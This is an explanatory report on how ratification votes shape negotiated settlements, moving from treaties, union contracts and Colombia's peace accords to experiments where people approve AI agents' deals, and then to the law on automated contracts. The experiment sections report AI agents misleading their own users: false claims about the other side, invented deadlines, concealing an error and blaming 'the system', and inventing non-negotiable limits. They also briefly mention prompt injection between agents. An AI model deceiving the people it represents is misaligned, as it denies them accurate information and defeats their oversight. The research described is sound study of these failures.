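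A Senate vote would not have made membership permanent either. In 2002, Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it thirty years earlier. In January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention itself. The advantage of a two-thirds vote is mainly political, since a deal that 67 senators have supported is less likely to become a target at the next election. The United States joined the Paris Agreement without having to build that support, but it was a party for almost nine years, whereas it never became a party to Kyoto.

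### A limit announced early and ignored

The Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution in time to warn the negotiators, but too late to shape the bargain. The American government had conceded the exemption for developing countries in 1995, two years before the Senate made removing it a condition. Similarly, if firm A's board wants B's parent company to guarantee any settlement, the board should tell its agent so before the agent agrees to leave the parent out of the talks.

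Once A's agent learns that B's parent will not take part, it can end the talks, write the condition into the settlement so that A is bound only once it receives the guarantee, or ask the board to drop the condition. Clinton's officials did none of these things. They signed an unconditional text and kept the condition as their own policy, so other governments could keep hoping that it would not matter.

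B's agent also has a reason to take the board's announcement seriously. If B changes its prices or gives up other claims believing that A's board is bluffing, it may be bound by terms it accepted only to please A. B could protect itself by making those concessions depend on the board's approval. The Europeans had no such protection for their concession on emissions trading, which stayed in the Protocol after the Americans pulled out.

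## What happens after voters or union members reject a settlement?

When ratifiers reject a settlement, the negotiators usually resume talks, and the ratifiers later approve either the same terms or revised ones. There are exceptions, however. The United States never joined the Treaty of Versailles or the Kyoto Protocol.

### How often do ratifiers refuse?

*Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (Simkin, 1967) gives an unusually full count of how often American union members voted down deals their own negotiators had made. The count comes from mediators at the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency that helps unions and employers reach agreement, which Simkin directed. The share of cases with at least one such rejection rose from 8.7% in the year to June 1964 to 14.2% in the year to June 1967.

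These figures cover only disputes difficult enough for a mediator to join the meetings, and the rate across all negotiations was much lower. The agency assigned mediators to another 12,000 to 14,000 cases a year in which they did not need to attend meetings, and it had no rejection figures for those. If members approved every deal in those cases, the 1967 rejection rate would fall from 14.2% to about 5%.

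Later figures are scarce. *Labor contract negotiations in the airline industry* (von Nordenflycht and Kochan, 2003) found that union members rejected at least one tentative agreement in 19% of 199 negotiations at American airlines between 1982 and 2002. The sample leaves out many small carriers, and half of the negotiations went to mediation. Evidence for recent years is mostly anecdotal. Jacobin's *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* (2026) describes a December 2022 meeting at which executives of large unionised companies complained that members kept voting agreements down, in some cases several times. This suggests rejections had become more common, but the article gives no rate.

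The US Senate rarely votes a treaty down. By 1999 it had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, or 1.4% of those it decided, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. In December 2012 the Senate rejected the convention on the rights of disabled people, which won 61 votes to 38, five short of the required two thirds (U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*).

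But this rate leaves out treaties on which the Senate never votes. A treaty stays pending until the Senate decides on it or the president withdraws it (ProQuest's *Senate Treaty Documents*). A labour convention that reached the Senate in August 1949 was still pending in 2006 (U.S. Senate's *Treaties*). No president submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. Presidents also increasingly choose agreements that need no two-thirds vote, according to Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022). The low rate therefore partly reflects presidents and Senate leaders avoiding votes they expect to lose.

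### Why members refused, and what they gained

In 1947, Congress told federal mediators to encourage secret votes on employers' final offers. According to Simkin, many people at the time believed that union members were more reasonable than their leaders. The rejections of the 1960s suggested otherwise, and so did a vote that the Canadian government ordered in 2025 on Canada Post's offers. About 69% of the postal workers who voted rejected them (Global News' *Canada Post offers rejected what next*).

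Simkin asked his mediators why members had refused, and they answered for about 1,520 cases. The most common cause, in 425 cases, was that members compared their deal with agreements reached elsewhere. Union politics played a part in 310 cases, and in 286 the leaders had misunderstood what members wanted. The mediators thought only 12% of the rejected deals would have passed with better ratification procedures, such as a secret ballot or a clear recommendation from the leaders. They also judged that a quarter of the rejections were tactical moves by the union or a faction within it. This last estimate is rough because the mediators seldom attended the members' meetings, but it suggests most of the refusals were sincere.

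The mediators also compared the first rejected agreement with the final one:

| Final agreement, compared with the first one rejected | Share of 1,543 cases |
|---|---|
| Same terms | 14% |
| Terms rearranged at no extra cost | 19% |
| Less than one cent an hour more per year | 14% |
| One cent an hour more per year, or better | 53% |

Simkin thought the true split between small gains and larger ones was closer to even, because mediators had wrongly counted some employers' offers as agreements. The table may also leave out the worst outcomes, rejections that ended bargaining for good, because mediators were supposed to record rejections that were followed by a final contract.

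In 62% of the rejection cases, members never went on strike, so any improvement cost them little. In the others, the rejection started a strike or prolonged one. Members who then won an extra cent or more an hour struck for about three additional weeks on average. A worker earning $3 an hour would lose $360 in three weeks. An extra cent in each year of a three-year contract would raise hourly pay by one cent in the first year, two in the second and three in the third, which comes to $120 at 2,000 hours a year. The worker would need an extra three cents each year to break even. In 43% of the strike cases, members gained less than a cent and lost an average of 19 days, so they almost certainly ended up worse off.

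Even the real gains may overstate the value of the vote. Simkin reports that employers who feared a rejection sometimes held something back. If an employer would have offered ten cents without a vote, it might instead offer eight and keep two for the second round. Members who reject the first offer then seem to win two cents, but they end up with the same ten cents they would have been offered without a vote. In a few cases, union leaders and managers designed a first settlement to fail so that serious bargaining could begin afterwards.

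### Boeing's machinists in 2024

In September 2024, negotiators for Boeing and the International Association of Machinists agreed on a contract for 33,000 workers, most of them near Seattle. The union's leaders recommended it because they could not promise that a strike would win more. Members still resented small raises over the previous decade and the loss of their traditional pension in 2014, and they overwhelmingly rejected it.

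| Date in 2024 | Raise over four years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 25% | 94% voted no, and the strike began the next day |
| 23 September | 30% | Boeing made the offer directly to workers, and the union held no vote |
| 23 October | 35% | 64% voted no |
| 4 November | 38% | 59% voted yes |

Bloomberg Law's *Boeing CEO's Effort to Rebuild Planemaker Suffers Strike Setback* (2024) reported the first two vote counts. Before the final vote, the union's leaders endorsed the 38% offer and warned that the next one might be worse. The strike had lasted 53 days.

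Most members probably gained from refusing the first deal. Boeing put their average pay at $75,608 a year, so 53 days without wages cost the average member about $11,000. If the raises came in equal yearly steps, a 38% increase instead of 25% was worth about $29,000 over four years. The final contract also restored an annual bonus that the first deal would have dropped, but it did not restore members' pension. The ratification payment rose from $3,000 to $12,000, although $5,000 of that replaced a retirement contribution that Boeing had offered in October.

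The second rejection was a smaller gamble. Raising the increase from 35% to 38% was worth roughly $6,800 over the contract, and the twelve extra days on strike cost about $2,500. Members could not know this when they voted, and a longer strike would have wiped out the gain.

The strike cost Boeing far more than the raise alone. It stopped production of the 737 MAX, the company's main source of cash, and S&P estimated the losses at more than $1 billion a month. Boeing delivered 57 aircraft in the last quarter of 2024, compared with 157 a year earlier, and sold more than $20 billion of new shares to repair its finances. In October it announced about 17,000 job cuts. The strike was only one cause of these troubles. Some of the workers who lost their jobs had no vote on the contract, and suppliers lost orders.

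### A narrower refusal in St. Louis

Workers at Boeing's military factories in and around St. Louis tried something similar in 2025, with less success. On the 84th day of their strike they rejected the company's fourth offer by 51% to 49%, although they had missed five paychecks (Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Defense Workers Reject Latest Offer, Extending Strike* (2025)). The offer would have raised wages by an average of 24% over five years. In November, after more than 100 days, they accepted a contract with a similar raise and a larger signing bonus. The last refusal cost them about eighteen days of pay, so it probably gained most of them little or nothing.

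Boeing was in a stronger position than it had been during the strike near Seattle. This strike involved about 3,200 workers and did not stop Boeing's main source of cash, and the company had begun hiring permanent replacements in September.

### When someone else decides after a "no"

In 2022, American railway workers voted on a deal brokered by the Biden administration. About 56% of voting members in the track workers' union rejected it (Supply Chain Dive). At another union, 50.87% of train crews rejected it, while the locomotive engineers approved it by 54% to 46% (People's World's *Members of largest rail unions split on ratifying proposed deal*).

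The track workers could not strike until five days after Congress returned in November, and talks resumed in the meantime (Trains' *Maintenance of way employees reject national contract with Class I railroads*). The talks produced no new agreement, and in early December Congress imposed the brokered terms on every union, including those whose members had rejected them. The House passed a separate bill for seven days of paid sick leave, but it failed in the Senate. Although the workers' votes did not change the terms, the dispute may have helped them eventually, because several railways later granted some sick leave in separate talks.

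Air Canada's flight attendants had even less control in September 2025. They could vote only on the wage portion of their contract. They rejected the wage proposal by 99.1%, with nearly 95% of members voting (Labor Notes' *Air Canada Flight Attendants Overwhelmingly Reject Wage Proposal* (2025)). The Maple's *Air Canada Flight Attendants Overwhelmingly Reject Wage Proposal* puts the proposed raise at 16% to 20% over four years. But the union had already agreed that if members rejected the proposal, wages would go to mediation and then, if necessary, to an arbitrator, without another strike.

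This kind of vote limits the damage from a refusal, because the other terms survive and flights continue. It also gives the employer less reason to improve its offer, since the worst outcome it faces is an arbitrator's decision.

### Colombia's two peace accords

On 2 October 2016, Colombian voters rejected a peace accord between their government and the FARC, a guerrilla army that had fought the state for 52 years. The "no" side won 50.2% to 49.8%, by fewer than 54,000 votes out of almost 13 million. President Juan Manuel Santos had chosen to hold the referendum and promised voters the final say.

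Neither side went back to war. Santos and the FARC's leaders kept the ceasefire that had begun on 29 August, and Santos extended it to the end of October and then to the end of the year. It survived a clash in November in which soldiers killed two guerrillas. The Constitutional Court had already ruled in July that a "no" would stop the president from carrying out that accord but leave him free to negotiate a new one.

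Santos then met leaders of the "no" campaign, including his predecessor Álvaro Uribe. The government sorted their several hundred proposals into 57 topics and took them to the FARC's negotiators in Havana. The two sides announced a new text on 12 November, 41 days after the referendum, and the government said it contained changes on 56 of the 57 topics. Under the revised accord:

- The FARC had to declare its assets and use them to compensate victims.
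- Only Colombian judges could sit on the special tribunal for crimes committed in the war.
- The tribunal had to define more precisely where convicted fighters would live and how far they could move.
- Only the parts on human rights and humanitarian law would gain constitutional rank, whereas the first accord would have given it to the whole text.

The FARC would not give way on the remaining topic, political participation. Its leaders could still run for office, even if the tribunal convicted them, and its future party kept ten guaranteed seats in Congress. Fighters who confessed fully would still avoid ordinary prison. These terms were among the opponents' main complaints, and Uribe called for voters to decide on the new text too.

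After Colombian voters rejected a peace agreement with the FARC in 2016, President Juan Manuel Santos sent a revised version to Congress instead of back to voters. The Senate approved it by 75 votes to 0 on 29 November, and the House by 130 to 0 the next day. Nobody voted against it because the party of former president Álvaro Uribe, which opposed the agreement, refused to vote.

### Was the second accord more legitimate?

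The first accord's opponents had a strong objection. Santos had put it to a public vote, lost, and then got approval from a Congress in which he had a majority. If negotiators can respond to a rejection simply by finding a friendlier ratifier, the first ratifier has little power to block a settlement.

His supporters could answer that Congress had approved a different text from the one voters rejected. The "no" vote had won opponents real changes, particularly on assets and judges. Turnout was only about 37%, so "no" voters made up around 18% of the electorate. That was a weak mandate for ending the peace process, although the "yes" vote was slightly smaller. Another referendum would have taken months, while thousands of armed fighters waited in camps.

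In December, the Constitutional Court accepted that Congress could complete the public approval process that began with the referendum. The following year it upheld a constitutional amendment requiring the state to carry out the accord in good faith for three presidential terms. This protection mattered when Iván Duque, an ally of Uribe, won the presidency in 2018. He objected to parts of the law governing the special tribunal, but Congress and the Court upheld the law.

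The second route therefore strengthened the accord's legal position and made its contents acceptable to somewhat more people. But it weakened the claim that Colombians had chosen the accord themselves, and Duque could campaign against the accord as something voters had refused. Santos would have had a better answer to this if he had said before the referendum who would approve a revised text after a "no". Deciding this in advance would also help firm A if its shareholders voted down a $5 million settlement. If the rules already let the board approve a revised settlement, the shareholders would know when they voted how much a refusal could achieve.

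### Why some rejected deals come back

| Case | Could talks reopen? | What held meanwhile? | Who paid for the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, near Seattle | Yes, as often as the parties wished | Nothing, since the workers were on strike | Workers, Boeing and its suppliers |
| American railways | Yes, until Congress imposed terms | The old contract, with no strike | Mostly workers, who waited for their raise |
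| Air Canada | Only on wages, before a mediator and then an arbitrator | The other agreed terms, with no strike | Mostly flight attendants, who waited for higher pay |
| Colombia | Yes, the Court had said so | A ceasefire with an end date | Fighters in camps and people in areas affected by the war |

At Boeing and in Colombia, both parties still preferred a deal to none, and the other side could partly meet the objections of those who voted no. Boeing could pay more, and the FARC could hand over assets. The negotiators' willingness to take those objections back to the other side also helped. Wilson was unwilling to do this when the Senate asked for reservations to the Treaty of Versailles.

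Rejection can instead lead to breakdown, as it did in Cyprus. In April 2004, Greek and Turkish Cypriots voted separately on a United Nations plan to reunite the island. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots approved it, but 76% of Greek Cypriots rejected it. The plan needed the approval of both communities, so it lapsed. Cyprus joined the European Union a week later as planned, so Greek Cypriots already had one of the main benefits that might have persuaded them to try again. The island is still divided.

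The side that rejects a settlement must still need something from the other side, and the other side must need the rejecting side's approval. China and India did not need the U.S. Senate's approval for the Kyoto Protocol.

A ceasefire keeps people alive while talks continue, and an old contract keeps trains running, but a comfortable interim arrangement also removes the pressure to finish. American airlines and their unions, for example, keep the old contract in force until they agree on a new one. Von Nordenflycht and Kochan found that negotiations there took an average of 18.5 months when members rejected an agreement and 13 months when they did not. Some of that difference probably comes from harder disputes, which would have taken longer anyway. The strike near Seattle, by contrast, was painful for both sides, and they settled in less than eight weeks. Colombia's ceasefire may have worked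 so well because it saved lives but had an end date.

AI agents could redraft a refused settlement quickly, but that would give B's agent the same reason Simkin's employers had to hold something back. The easier it is for A's board to refuse and try again, the less B should offer the first time.

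## What have experiments found when people must approve an AI agent's deal?

The bargains in experiments on human approval of AI agents' deals, such as selling a bicycle or swapping coloured chips, are much smaller than a labour contract or a peace accord. But researchers can run the same negotiation hundreds of times, with and without someone the agent must answer to, which they can't do with a Senate vote.

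Pan and colleagues' test environment, PRESENT, comes closest to a ratification rule because the user on one side, played by a language model, must consent to the deal.

### What the user's involvement was worth

Pan and colleagues used seven bargaining games. In five of them, the payoffs depend on a single number, such as the price of a used car or one player's share of $100. In the other two, the two sides divide several kinds of item that they value differently, such as food, water and firewood. The agents were eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and each negotiation had the same model on both sides.

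The side with a user gained 13.7% on average, but the gain varied widely by game and model. It was about 36% in a game where the parties haggle over one good and 26% when they split $100, but close to zero in the two games with several kinds of item. By model, it ranged from 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, which could be due to chance, to 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Much of the gain probably came at the other side's expense. In the five single-number games, the two sides' payoffs from any agreement add up to a fixed total, so a seller who gets $5 more leaves the buyer with $5 less. The two games in which a well-chosen trade can help both sides produced no reliable gain. Some of the gain could have come from fewer talks ending without a deal. Agents with a user mostly bargained harder. They made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without a user, and usually conceded in smaller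 steps. If firms A and B both had attentive humans behind their agents, they might bargain for longer and still settle at $5 million.

### Instructions mattered more than the veto

In a smaller set of runs with four of the models, Pan and colleagues varied the user's powers to see which ones mattered.

| What the user did | Payoff compared with no user | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
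|---|---|---|
| Instructed, answered questions and decided on the deal | +24.0% | 13.4% |
| The same, and could also read the agents' exchange | +22.2% | 13.9% |
| Instructed and answered questions, with no final decision | +22.5% | 4.3% |
| Instructed at the start, then sent stock replies | +18.6% | 9.7% |
| Sent stock replies throughout | +0.9% | 8.5% |

Taking away the user's final decision reduced the gain only from 24.0% to 22.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from what users told their agents before and during the negotiation.

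The veto may still be useful. If its main benefit is stopping rare but very bad deals, an average can hide that benefit. A veto also gives a negotiator leverage only if the opponent expects the ratifier to use it, and this comparison did not vary what the opponent expected. Still, a company that wants better terms would gain more by briefing its agent well than by requiring a person to approve the final deal.

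### False reports to the ratifier

Across all eight models, agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of runs. Most of these cases were misreporting (which includes leaving out an important alternative), which occurred in 13% of runs. In one run, an agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower, but the seller had never said so. Another agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, even though the game had no time limit.

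The rate depended heavily on the model. It was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 16% for Claude Sonnet 5 and two of the Qwen models, and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Without Haiku, the average falls to about 9%. These percentages are based on labels assigned by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its labels agreed fairly well with a human researcher's on a sample of 20 negotiations, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

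Requiring consent seems to create many of these false reports. When Pan and colleagues removed the final decision, the rate fell from 13.4% to 4.3%. They note that the request for consent is a key point at which an agent describes the deal, so removing it gives the agent fewer chances to misdescribe it. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became more honest. A ratification rule depends on this request, because that is when the ratifier learns what the agent has agreed to.

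One run shows how an agent can mislead the user who must approve its deal, and how showing the user the real terms can help. The parties were dividing three books, two hats and a ball. The other side offered the user both hats and kept the rest. The agent told its user that the offer also included the ball, and the user told it to accept. The agent's private reasoning shows that it then noticed the mistake, but instead of admitting it, the agent told the user that the system was asking them to confirm a different deal. The test software had attached the real terms to the request, so the user saw that the ball was missing and refused.

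The refusal corrected the false report, but it was not obviously a good decision. The hats alone were worth 6 points to the user, the hats and ball 7, and no deal 0, so the user risked 6 points to get back to an offer the other side had never made.

In the lawsuit, A's board could protect itself in the same way by receiving the settlement text directly from the software that recorded it. The board could then spot a wrong figure, but it still wouldn't know that A's agent had failed to mention B's $5.3 million offer from earlier in the week. A director with access to the whole exchange could find that offer by reading it. In the experiment, agents misled users just as often when the users could read the exchange, although Pan and colleagues counted the false statements, not how many users believed them.

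The correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payoff was close to zero, so a board also could not tell from the prices its agent obtained whether the agent's reports were true.

### Limits that the user never set

Agents with a user also misrepresented that user to the other side. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs with a user and 2.9% of runs without one. One user said its target was "not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to make up a tougher one, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

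This looks like the tactic Schelling described, but runs in which agents hardened a preference had only slightly better payoffs (a typical correlation of 0.08). The tactic could also hurt a ratifier who wanted the deal. If A's board would sign at $4.8 million but its agent calls $5.2 million non-negotiable, B may give up and prepare for trial, and the board will never get to vote.

Agents also made false or misleading statements to the other side more often, in 5.5% of runs, up from 2.6%. Most were errors about the state of the talks, such as an agent claiming that an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase. If a human on each side had to approve the deal, B's agent might repeat such an error from A's agent to B's board, which would then vote on a false account.

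### A user who leaves everything to the agent

Users who answered every request with a reply like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing on average in the main set of runs (−0.3%), and their agents still misled or pressured them in 8.6% of cases. In one, the agent said it would make a counteroffer but accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system".

This suggests that automatic approval would bring little of the benefit people expect from human involvement. Making a person nominally responsible for a deal does not improve its terms, and the agent may mislead that person.

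However, the passive user is a poor model of a manager who signs without reading. Under PRESENT's rules, an agent with a user learns the user's preferences by asking, so a passive user also withholds information that most managers would include in their original instructions. A manager who briefs the agent carefully and then approves whatever comes back is more like the user who took part only in the opening consultation and gained 7.0%. The passive user also gave stock replies throughout the negotiation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of approving the final deal unread. Measuring that effect would require keeping the briefing and consultation the same and changing only how carefully the user reads the final text.

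### People who could edit the AI's offers

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a final sample of 243 people, in 81 groups of three, who traded coloured chips that each player privately valued differently. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Each group played three games, each with a different form of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

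| Form of help | Who decides | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The AI suggests a move, and the player accepts, edits or ignores it | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | The player drafts a move, and the AI comments on it | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | The AI makes the move, and the player cannot change it | 19% | +8.4 points |

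The remaining 21% of players preferred no AI help. Players who chose the Advisor often mentioned control, and one liked having help while keeping "full control". They had not been told in the instructions that the AI traded better than most people, so their choice does not show that they would knowingly accept worse trades to keep control.

The last column compares each form of help with 72 earlier groups that played without AI and captured about 54% of the possible gains. Only the Delegate's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it lost significance when Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three forms of help (p = 0.10). The estimate also implies that groups using the Delegate captured about 62%, more than the 59.5% that the AI agents captured in simulations without humans. That is possible, but it is another reason to treat the gain as tentative.

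Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people ignored good suggestions or made them more timid. In Advisor games, players used the AI for 55% of their proposals. They sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged, and when they edited one, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. In Coach games, only about 30% of players changed a proposal after getting the AI's comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their first answer 96% of the time.

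The edits themselves seem to have done little harm, though. Accepted trades that began as Advisor suggestions created an average joint gain of 3.20 in the game's units, almost as much as the Delegate's 3.29. The gap was larger for trades that players designed without AI, which created 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. The Delegate's good offers may have raised the standard for everyone, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger players may have chosen to work without AI in the Delegate games. Time pressure also mattered, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI used more than ten of them, which left Advisor users little time to review a suggestion.

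The Advisor's user can rewrite an offer before anyone else sees it, but a ratifier can only accept or refuse the agreed text. A ratifier who dislikes a lopsided but profitable trade has to reject it, while the Advisor's user could make it slightly smaller. The players' preference for cautious, even swaps could therefore do more harm under a ratification rule than it did in this game. It could also do some good in a long business relationship, since an even swap can build trust that a nine-turn game does not reward.

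### Deals that nobody had to approve

In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents made deals without human approval, and people judged the deals only afterwards. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic ran the market four times, but employees exchanged goods based on only one run. In two of the others, it gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, without telling them. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were noticeable. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

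The employees did not seem to notice a difference between the deals Opus and Haiku got them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be chance.

If these people had held a veto, they would probably have approved most of the weaker agent's deals. The bike's owner might well have been happy with $38 if nobody had mentioned $65. People deciding whether to approve a deal compare it with having no deal, so a veto can stop a sale below the owner's minimum but not one above it that a better agent would have made at a higher price. Similarly, firm A's veto would not stop a settlement at $4.3 million when B would have paid $5.2 million.

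Approval would have been more useful for another participant, whose agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. He would have spotted the problem immediately, but a ten-minute interview had not revealed that he owned the snowboard.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how much agents miss in this way. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Each employee and their agent then separately ranked ten books. They agreed on which book was better in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how the agents traded.

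A person who can refuse a trade can supply the missing information, but only after the agents have agreed on the trade. According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took books that ranked lower on their person's list so that everyone would get one. If every participant in such a market had a veto, one reader who refused a book could undo a trade that other people's trades depended on. Asking that reader about the book before the agents closed the deal would be much less disruptive. According to the same report, Anthropic is still considering how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation.

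### People who approve too readily

The players in the chip game interfered with the AI a lot, but users of coding agents and similar software often approve whatever the agent asks to do. These agents request permission for single actions, such as running a command or deleting a file, so this evidence is only indirectly relevant to settlements.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was involved in 80 cases. Some users switch on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, including some of the 80, the request did not tell the user enough. For example, a user might approve a routine-looking command without knowing that it would run harmful code from another file. These numbers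 do not measure how often review worked, because the researchers collected reports of problems.

Fewer requests may not be enough to make people careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do freely, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. These users saw fewer requests for actions beyond what the task needed, but they approved a larger share of them than users of the other designs did. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead, though this is not an approval rate because it leaves out the requests they refused.

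Fatigue is only one explanation for such approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also mentions habit and pressure to deliver work on time, and warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. One practitioner refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary those refusals had set. A board could face the same uncertainty if it refused a settlement and its agent came back with the same terms in different words.

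Older research on computer security, summarised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), found similar habits. Few people read or understand permission screens, and people tend to accept any dialogue that looks like familiar boilerplate. The paper adds that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action. A $5 million payment due in thirty days looks harmless to A's board unless the directors also know that B is about to run out of cash.

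The chip traders and the coders may have behaved differently because they faced different kinds of decisions. The traders each made a few decisions about quantities they understood, in a game they thought of as theirs. The coders faced long series of technical requests that interrupted their work. If so, a board that votes on one large settlement a year will behave more like the traders, and an employee who approves two hundred refunds a day will behave more like the coders. Nobody has tested this with negotiated deals.

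### Catching bad deals and blocking good ones

Human review can do both, and whether it helps on balance depends on how often it does each. Suppose A has 1,000 disputes like the one with B, and every refused settlement leads to a trial. In 900 of them, A's agent brings back a good settlement, worth $1 million more to A than a trial. In the other 100, it brings back a bad one, worth $1 million less. The reviewers below are invented, but the experiments found habits like theirs.

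| Reviewer | Bad settlements refused | Good settlements refused | Net effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | gains $5 million |
| Approves nearly everything | 10 of 100 | 9 of 900 | gains $1 million |
| Reads carefully but dislikes lopsided terms | 50 of 100 | 180 of 900 | loses $130 million |

The careless reviewer does little good or harm. The attentive reviewer who prefers even splits does far more harm by mistakenly refusing good settlements, which greatly outnumber bad ones. If half of the agent's settlements were bad, even this reviewer would be worth having. Mistaken refusals would also do less harm if the talks could reopen, as they usually do after union members vote a contract down.

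None of these experiments on negotiated deals measured both kinds of error. Removing the final decision in PRESENT had only a small effect, which suggests that useful and harmful refusals in those games were rare or roughly cancelled each other out. In Project Deal, people could recognise a duplicate snowboard but not a poor price. The case for review is therefore strongest where the ratifier knows something the agent does not, and weaker where only someone who knows the market could see the agent's mistake.

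Even an attentive reviewer would miss some harms. 凤凰网科技 also describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one, an agent tried to extract private information from its opponent using a prompt injection, a message written to manipulate another AI system. After such an attack, the final terms might look normal even if they were worse than the victim could otherwise have got.

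### From small bargains to lawsuits and treaties

The stakes in these experiments were low. Players in the chip game earned an average bonus of $4.50, and half the items in Project Deal sold for $12 or less. People who overlook a $2.68 difference on a second-hand lamp might study a settlement closely if the same proportion, about 13%, came to $670,000. They might also hire a lawyer to check it, which none of these experiments allowed.

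But a larger deal is also harder to review. The simulated users in PRESENT had an explicit formula for what each outcome was worth, and they never got tired or ran short of time. A director has to compare a long settlement document with a trial whose result nobody knows. The researchers could score a refused trade of hats and balls exactly, but a board that accepts $5 million may not know even afterwards whether it voted correctly, because it never finds out what the court would have awarded.

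These experiments also did not test disagreement among ratifiers, because a single user or player decided based on their own payoff. The Turkish parliament and the machinists at Boeing voted as groups, and many members cared about things their negotiators had misjudged, such as the future of the Iraqi Kurds or a pension lost ten years earlier. An experiment closer to those cases would have AI agents negotiate for a group whose members want different things, then let the members vote.

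## Does a human signature make an AI-negotiated agreement binding and legitimate?

In the United States, two AI agents can make a binding contract that no human has read. A human signature is legally necessary only if another rule requires one or the parties have agreed to wait for one.

### Contracts without human review

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, reproduced in the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The people who set up and use the software supply the intention that contract law requires. If the agents for firms A and B settle at $5 million, and neither firm has told the other that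 its board must approve, the firms probably have a contract.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 takes the same approach to interstate and foreign commerce. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped form it, provided their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That condition leaves open whether A's agent was acting for A when it accepted the offer, which is the point A and B are most likely to dispute. A can still argue fraud or mistake. The rule does not cover wills, divorces or official court documents.

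The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because no natural person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

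Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives a firm a narrow way to escape a surprising result. B may not rely on an action by A's agent if A could not reasonably have expected it and B knew, or should have known, that A did not expect it. B should have realised that something was wrong if A's agent accepted $50,000 for a claim worth $5 million, but would have no reason to think so if it accepted $4.3 million. The article would also help A if B had tricked the agent by planting an instruction to accept, because B could hardly claim that A had expected the result. When a counterparty's message contained a planted instruction, the models Liu tested followed it in 5% to 57% of episodes, depending on the model.

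The Model Law also allows for a ratification rule. According to UNCITRAL's guide, a court may refuse to give effect to an automated action if the parties' contract required human involvement. A and B can therefore agree at the start that no acceptance counts until a named person on each side has signed. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for businesses, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

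Making a deal "subject to board approval" may not leave the parties free to walk away before the board approves it. In *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune* (1987), a loan commitment was subject to approval by Tribune's board, but the parties had also called it a "binding agreement". A federal court in New York held that Tribune had to negotiate the remaining terms in good faith. AI agents that write "agreed" to each other could cause the same confusion. A safer clause would state that neither side owes the other anything until both humans have signed.

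### When a private approval rule fails

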